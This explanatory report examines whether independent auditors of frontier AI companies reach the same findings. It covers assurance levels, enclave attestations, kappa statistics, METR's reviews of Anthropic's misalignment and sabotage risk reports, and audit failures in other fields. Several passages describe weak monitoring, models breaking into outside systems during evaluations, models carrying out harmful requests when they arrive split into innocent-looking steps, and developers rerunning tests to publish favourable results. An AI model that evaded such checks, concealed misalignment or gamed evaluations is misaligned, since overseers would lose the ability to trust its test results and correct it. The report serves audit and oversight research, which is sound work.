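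The same paper suggests rotating evaluators to stop them from growing too close to the company. This would partly address the worry about capture that Chiodo and Edwards share, but each new team would have to learn how the company works. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few independent evaluators could supply one such team, let alone a second to replace it.

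Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors can draw this kind of "adverse inference". Two auditors denied the same logs would then be less likely to reach opposite conclusions because one trusted the company and the other suspected it.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors who do different amounts of work will often find different things. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its AI Assurance Level, so that readers know how far to rely on it. The costs in the table are their own estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain.

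| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, intentional concealment |
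| 2, moderate | Several months, about $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything inside the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, and undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
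| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at level 1 might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at level 2 might later discover that the company had picked its most favourable test results. Both reports could be accurate, but without the levels, a reader might think one auditor was incompetent.

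The levels also determine how much of the protocol an auditor can carry out. At level 1, auditors run their own tests but largely take the company's statements on trust. Starting at level 2, they re-perform a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 4, several teams would verify the company separately, sharing nothing that could lead them all to the same mistake, which would be the best test of whether auditors agree. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. For now, they recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

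They also warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined but wrong about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine a company's public chatbot and miss an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the report no longer describes the system in use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when other software breaks it into innocent-looking steps. If a company protects its public service well but stores its model weights carelessly, a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

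Auditors could all repeat the test of Model X perfectly and still make the same abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, and to list the assumptions under which a finding about one system would apply to the whole company. An insurer would learn very little about the safety of Model X's developer from a level 1 report on the model.

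### Proving that a test took place

Much of the argument over access arises because the developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions. A *secure enclave* can protect both the weights and the questions. It is a sealed area inside a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there.

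In a typical arrangement, the developer and the evaluator first inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the weights and the evaluator loads the questions, both encrypted. The program runs inside the enclave and releases only the results they agreed to share. The processor produces an *attestation*, a statement signed with a secret key stored in the hardware. The attestation can include hashes of the program, the weights, the questions and the results. A second auditor can check the signature and compare the hashes with those in the protocol.

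Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Running a frontier model this way, with all the tools it needs for a long hacking task, would be much harder.

If the hardware is sound, an attestation is strong evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result. It doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless the company's public servers produce attestations too. It also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would have about an even chance of passing Model X's test at least once in 20 runs on fresh sets of networks. Its developer could then publish a genuine attestation for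 that run alone. To prevent this, the protocol would need a tamper-evident log of every run.

An attestation can't show that the test was good. A grading program that mistakes every "sorry" for a refusal would be just as wrong inside an enclave, but its result would carry a valid signature. The auditors would have no reason to dispute which model and questions produced the figure, but they would still have to read the replies to find out that it was wrong.

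## Do independent evaluators of the same AI system agree?

In the few cases described here where more than one party examined the same frontier model, they often reached similar verdicts. But they usually shared some evidence, and sometimes reached the same verdict for very different reasons. Counting matching verdicts is a useful place to start, though it would miss both problems.

### Agreement beyond chance

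Suppose two auditors separately judge the same 20 safety claims, with these results:

| | Auditor B accepts | Auditor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A accepts | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Auditor A rejects | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The two auditors agree on 16 of the 20 claims, or 80 per cent. Much of that agreement could be chance, because each auditor accepts 70 per cent of the claims. If each had accepted 70 per cent at random, both would accept a given claim 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would reject it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58 per cent of the time.

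*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These auditors achieved about half the agreement possible beyond chance. Twenty claims are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.94. With 200 claims in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.66.

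Kappa can be low even when auditors agree on most claims, if they accept nearly all of them. Suppose two auditors check 20 claims. Both accept 16, and each accepts two of the other four that the other auditor rejects. They agree on 80 per cent of the claims, but because each accepts 90 per cent, chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement, and kappa is −0.11. Auditors may well accept nearly all published safety claims, since a company is unlikely to publish many that it expects an auditor to reject. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore also publish the table of counts used to calculate it.

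A high kappa doesn't show that the auditors are right, either. Four of the 12 claims that both accepted could be false, and kappa would still be 0.52. Auditors are more likely to make the same mistake if they share tools. If two auditors each have an independent 20 per cent chance of overlooking a piece of evidence, both will overlook it 4 per cent of the time. That rises to 20 per cent if they rely on the same search program and it misses the evidence 20 per cent of the time.

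Investigators already use AI to search records that are too long for people to read, but Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, called the tools they used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Evaluators can also share errors that come from the test environment. Anthropic found that all four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems occurred in evaluations that were built by the same partner and mistakenly connected to the internet. Several teams using that partner's tests could all have wrongly assumed that their models were in a sealed simulation.

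### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have tried running tests together. According to UK AISI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", meaning false statements about a text the model has been given. They concluded that small differences in method, and techniques used to optimise a model, could affect the results. This is a modest finding, but it came from expert teams that were trying to cooperate, on a model whose weights anyone could download. Auditors working separately on a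 model kept on a company's servers would have more ways to reach different results.

The network's second exercise, published in 2025, covered two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes compared an automated grader's verdicts with human graders' verdicts and found that the automated grader still needed human oversight. Different institutes handled different languages, so a difference between two institutes' scores could come from the language, the translation or the graders. A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking.

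These exercises were meant to improve methods, not to measure how often institutes agree. To measure agreement, a network could ask two institutes to run the same test independently in the same language, then compare their verdicts on each reply.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards to allow the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

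Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. So o3 did fairly well in both companies' tests. Anthropic's finding is reassuring because the company had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor's model.

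Refusal rates and error rates are hard to combine into one judgement of a model. In a test of factual questions, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, while its own reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers. Suppose one model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and refuses the other 70. Another answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and refuses 10. An evaluator who cares most about avoiding false answers will prefer the first model, while one who cares most about useful answers will prefer the second, even though both have the same data.

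OpenAI and Anthropic did not both run the same agreed test on the same model, and OpenAI cautioned that exact comparisons would be hard to make fairly because each company knew its own models much better. The pilot therefore tested whether competitors could examine each other's models at all, more than whether their findings would agree.

### Two ratings of the same companies

Projects that rate whole companies face the same difficulty. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts graded companies' conduct. In the same month SaferAI, a French non-profit, published percentage scores for how well companies manage risk. Five companies appeared in both:

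| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The two projects use different scales, so a C+ can't be compared directly with 35 per cent. The order of the companies is easier to compare. Of the ten possible pairs among the five companies, the projects put the same company ahead in eight. They rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders, and Meta and xAI tie in the Index. A random ordering would match the Index this well only about one time in 15, so the raters were probably responding to some of the same things.

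But these could include how much a company publishes, and publishing more can improve a company's rating without making its models safer. The Index also covers more topics, such as the harm that current products cause, so the two projects can reasonably disagree about Meta. Stelling and colleagues' framework study gave similar scores, but it is not an independent third assessment because the researchers worked at SaferAI.

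### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability?

Company ratings combine so many questions that disagreements are hard to trace, but a claim about a particular ability is easier to analyse. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a "leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses public evidence to examine the two skills separately.

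For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch also found two reasons why the sceptics had reached a different answer. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them, so those tests were too easy to measure the gap between them. Epoch resolved much of the disagreement by matching each score to a version and adding harder tests.

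The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so much of the rise could have come from extra spending. Epoch also considered curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch therefore accepted Anthropic's claim about exploitation but found it unclear how large an advance the model was at finding flaws, a difference that a single verdict on the "leap" would have hidden.

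AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps, based on the UK institute's own tests. Epoch AI included the institute's scores in its index, along with scores from a test that Anthropic built and ran itself, and large jumps on both contributed to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The findings from Anthropic, the institute and Epoch are therefore not three independent results, and a scoring error by the institute would also have affected Epoch's estimate.

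Epoch made its choices easy to check. For example, the makers of the ExploitGym benchmark estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch treated 65 per cent as the maximum score. It reported that any maximum of 50 per cent or more would have led to similar results, including the 60 per cent that a second auditor might prefer.

Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch had to leave this result out of its index because the index required the average number of steps completed, which the institute had not published.

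### The same verdict for different reasons

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It had called the risk "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, a blog post about the newer report). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

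Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The table compares their reasons with the claims in Anthropic's report.

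| Possible reason for low risk | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| The models couldn't do much harm unnoticed | They are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | Limited ability is the main reason for agreeing |
| The models are not severely misaligned | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | The report cannot confidently rule out misalignment |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | They are "likely" or "somewhat likely" to, depending on the kind of misalignment | Monitoring seems weaker than the public evidence suggests |

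Recording only auditors' verdicts can make them appear to agree when their reasons differ. Suppose two auditors estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that a model is misaligned, that it could then cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and that the safeguards would fail. Auditor A, who trusts the training, estimates these at 5, 20 and 30 per cent. Auditor B, who relies mainly on the model's limited capabilities, estimates them at 50, 1 and 60 per cent. Both calculate a risk of 0.3 per cent.

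If the next model is much more capable and both auditors raise the middle figure to 50 per cent, Auditor A's estimate rises to 0.75 per cent and Auditor B's to 15 per cent. Although they agreed about the old model, they would give a board opposite advice about the new one. METR's view has the same practical implication, because its main reason for reassurance weakens as models improve.

Access also affected METR's view. Its reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who reasoned the same way from the public version alone could have been more reassured. Whatever the motive, the redactions removed evidence that counted against the company.

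Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any mistake in Anthropic's data would have affected both parties' conclusions. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication, which is to Anthropic's credit given how critical the review was. Company vetoes still make agreement hard to measure across many reviews, because outsiders may never learn about the blocked ones.

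Another limitation of earlier reviews is that one reviewer had seen another's draft. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published an internal review and a METR review alongside it. METR received a draft of the internal review for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received Anthropic's draft internal review, along with five passages missing from the public report. Reading another reviewer's draft helps an evaluator find points that need checking, but it makes it harder to tell whether the two would agree on their own, since the second may adopt the first one's view of which questions matter.

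METR (2026) also rejected one of Anthropic's conclusions, finding in May 2026 that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from automated research. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report, and published both versions with an account of how they differed. Publishing only the update would have hidden the extent of the initial disagreement. Studies of agreement need those first judgements, because two parties who negotiate for long enough can usually find wording that both accept.

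### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

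Anthropic's threshold is also relative to an earlier pace, but it concerns overall progress, and nobody knows how well results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work.

Lorica also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Two auditors with the same files could therefore reach estimates on either side of Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR's own judgement was not unanimous either. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes it to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment.

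Anthropic and METR were closer in their estimates of the speed-up from AI than their public statements suggest. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

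In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic agreed about the danger and gave similar estimates, but described the models' position relative to the threshold differently. An "undecided" verdict for estimates close to 2 would have suited this evidence better.

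METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusions against the full evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, which is a good reason to commission one.

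### Keeping two teams apart

None of the comparisons above had two outside teams assess the same frontier safety claim independently and with equal access to the evidence. The investigations of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour during the UK institute's hacking exercise come fairly close, since Anthropic published its assessment alongside a separate one from the institute. But both had reasons to prefer some explanations over others, because Anthropic had built the model and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was its normal practice at the time.

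A developer could test agreement directly, without new technology, by giving two teams the same files, model versions and amount of time, and asking each to submit its verdict and reasons before seeing the other's. For the August risk report, the teams could have judged each of the eight main claims about misalignment separately. That would have shown whether they agreed about ability, training and safeguards, not just about the word "low".

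The main obstacle is cost. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, two audits at even the lowest level they describe would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million. One company's report would also contain too few claims to estimate kappa precisely, so researchers would have to combine results from several companies or have many auditors judge a smaller set of files.

Knowing how often auditors disagree would be useful because a company can exploit the disagreement. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe model. A developer that could try all five and publish only the most favourable result would get an approval about 67 per cent of the time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public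 analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. That work could naturally include a few double audits, in which two auditors assess the same system.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence. If Cotra is right, a high kappa on today's claims might show only that auditors interpret vague words the same way.

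Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Publishing evidence is cheaper than a second audit and can involve many more critics, but it works badly when the evidence is redacted. Even METR's Hugging Face report, which Cotra offers as a fairly good example, did not include the investigators' prompts or code, so another team could question METR's interpretation of the incident but not repeat the whole analysis.

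## What do older kinds of audit show about agreement between auditors?

Nobody has yet published a proper double audit of a frontier AI company, so the best evidence on how often outside assessors agree comes from fields where several have assessed the same organisations for years. Four cases are especially useful because each had a different problem: how assessors measured, how companies paid them, what criteria they had to apply, and which cases reached them.

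### Ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct

Investors can buy ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings, which score how well a company treats the environment, its workers and its shareholders. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. A company in the top tenth of one agency's list could be below average on another's.

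Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and that credit raters work from financial accounts, which have had a century to become standardised. "ESG performance" has no agreed definition. Conflicts of interest don't obviously explain the lower agreement among ESG ratings, because investors pay for those, while companies pay for their own credit ratings.

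To find out where the ESG raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category and split the disagreement into three parts. The last column of the table adds invented equivalents for AI.

| Source of disagreement | Average share | Example from company ratings | Equivalent in an AI audit |
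|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: different indicators for the same topic | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One auditor counts single jailbreak attempts, another counts sets of 100 |
| Scope: different topics | 38% | Only one agency considers lobbying | Only one auditor considers theft of the model |
| Weight: different importance for the same topic | 6% | One agency gives labour practices more weight than another does | One auditor gives hacking more weight than another does |

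A small example shows how the split works. Suppose Rater A calculates a company's rating as 0.6 × labour + 0.4 × lobbying, while Rater B uses 0.5 × labour + 0.5 × water. On scales where 0 is average, A gives the company 1 for labour and 0.5 for lobbying, and B gives it −0.5 for labour and 1 for water. The ratings are 0.8 and 0.25, a gap of 0.55. The topics that only one rater covers contribute 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3. If both raters gave labour the average of their two weights, 0.55, their different labour scores would contribute 0.55 × 1.5, or 0.825. The remaining 0.025 comes from the difference in weights. The difference in scope therefore offsets part of the large disagreement about labour, so the gap between the final ratings understates that disagreement.

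Some of the measurement disagreements are hard to excuse. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, but the scores from the two agencies that rated it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from one pair of agencies were negatively correlated, so a company that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

Part of the disagreement was also systematic, in that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts may specialise in companies instead of topics, so a good general impression of a company influences every score. An AI auditor who admired a developer's security team might similarly be too generous about its biology tests. Having different people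 judge different claims could help.

The exact shares depend on the method. With a different set of categories, measurement accounted for 60 per cent of the disagreement, and with a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight contributed little in either case. A shared list of topics would therefore help AI auditors agree, but much of their disagreement could remain unless their criterion also specified how to measure each topic.

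### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Even when a measurement is well defined, auditors may misreport it if they have a reason to. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and compare the readings with legal limits, which are far clearer than most criteria in AI safety.

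The rules against cheating also looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator rarely checked the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

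Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the state regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
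- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

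Under the old system, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of repeat readings. Auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd. The new system reduced the auditors' figure to 39 per cent, which was still higher than the 14 per cent for repeat readings.

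Agreement between these auditors would not have been evidence that they were accurate. They reported that 93 per cent of plants under the old system met the particle limit, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent of plants exceeded it.

Incompetence doesn't explain the false reports, because some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The plants also responded, cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. Nearly all of the fall came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where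 plants expected to be punished for a bad report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could just keep the money, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed to please the plant would have a reason to stay lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the trial did not randomise when the bonus started. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeat the readings could start colluding with the auditors.

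The regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random and that the plants pay a fixed price, so companies can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

The AI companies in the White House accord will choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants used to. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people observe a "cooling-off" period before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat results support putting more effort into payment models, because certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence all failed there while the plants controlled the fee.

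### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Auditors of social media companies in the European Union often have only a phrase to judge against, rather than a numerical limit like the one Gujarat's auditors had. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the task as assessing compliance with all of a platform's DSA obligations at "a reasonable level of assurance". The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of the law quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

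The European Commission added detailed rules on procedure. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain that auditors must describe their tests, justify their sample sizes and sampling methods, and account for regional and linguistic differences when assessing risks. But neither the law nor the rules specify how much evidence is enough for a positive opinion. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and auditors decide what that means in each case.

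*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It compared how the auditors had handled the same provisions on explanations of recommendation algorithms, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. The audits had all followed the same standard, ISAE 3000, but the paper found significant inconsistencies in the auditors' methods. It also found little technical depth in their assessment of AI systems.

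Article 27 of the law, on recommendation algorithms, shows how this can happen. A platform must explain in "plain and intelligible language" which criteria are "most significant" in deciding what its users see. The law defines neither phrase, so platforms and auditors have had to set their own benchmarks. Suppose one auditor checks that the terms of service contain such an explanation and that a lawyer has approved it. Another asks 200 users to read it and answer questions about it, then creates test accounts to check whether the listed criteria have the most influence. The first could give a positive opinion and the second a negative one on the same explanation, and both could defend their reading of the law.

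Checking only the documents can also lead an auditor to confirm something false. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gave users for its recommendations. The researchers used accounts that had never posted a comment, but TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that the explanations existed and were easy to read would have missed that these were false.

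Brown, whose firm sells such audits, gives a similar account from the auditors' side. Most of the DSA's requirements concern procedure, such as whether a platform has assessed its risks and followed its own policies, and the large accounting firms could audit these. There were almost no criteria for the behaviour of algorithms, so each firm put together its own from the text of the law and internal rules about what would suffice.

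Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test platforms directly, by simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them. This would catch false explanations like TikTok's, but it would not make auditors agree unless they also shared a protocol. They acknowledge that seemingly small choices, such as how a test account is set up or how long it stays logged in, can change the conclusion, much as rewording a prompt can change an AI model's score. They also warn that standards could become too rigid to fit different platforms and new algorithms. Some common tests for each article would still let readers compare one platform's "positive" with another's, which is hard to do when the result depends partly on which firm did the audit. Auditors could add their own tests to the common ones.

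### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City, by contrast, put the formula in the rules. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor has to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

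impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40 per cent) and 160 of 500 women (32 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 0.32/0.40, or 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Two auditors with the same data should get the same result, which is not true of most AI safety criteria.

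However, they may not have the same data. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools records from several employers, if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If the pooled selection rates were 40 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women, the impact ratio would be 0.95, and the employer in the example could publish that figure instead of 0.80. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law sets no failing ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

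Employers have even more discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and under the city's rules a tool whose score counts for no more than any other factor can fall outside that definition. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Some of the other employers may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not count. An outsider cannot distinguish these employers from ones that broke the law, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

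Official checkers disagreed too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The formula could not prevent this disagreement, because it applies only after somebody has decided that a company needs an audit.

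An AI safety framework has a similar loophole if the company's own verdict on a model partly determines whether outsiders review the evidence, as at Anthropic. If every frontier developer had to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why it did not need one, outsiders could at least see which companies had exempted themselves.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

The problems in these four cases don't depend on the technology, but the remedies are harder to transfer to AI. An AI company that pays its auditor, picks the criteria and decides which models need an audit has the same opportunities to avoid a bad result as a textile plant or an employer in New York.

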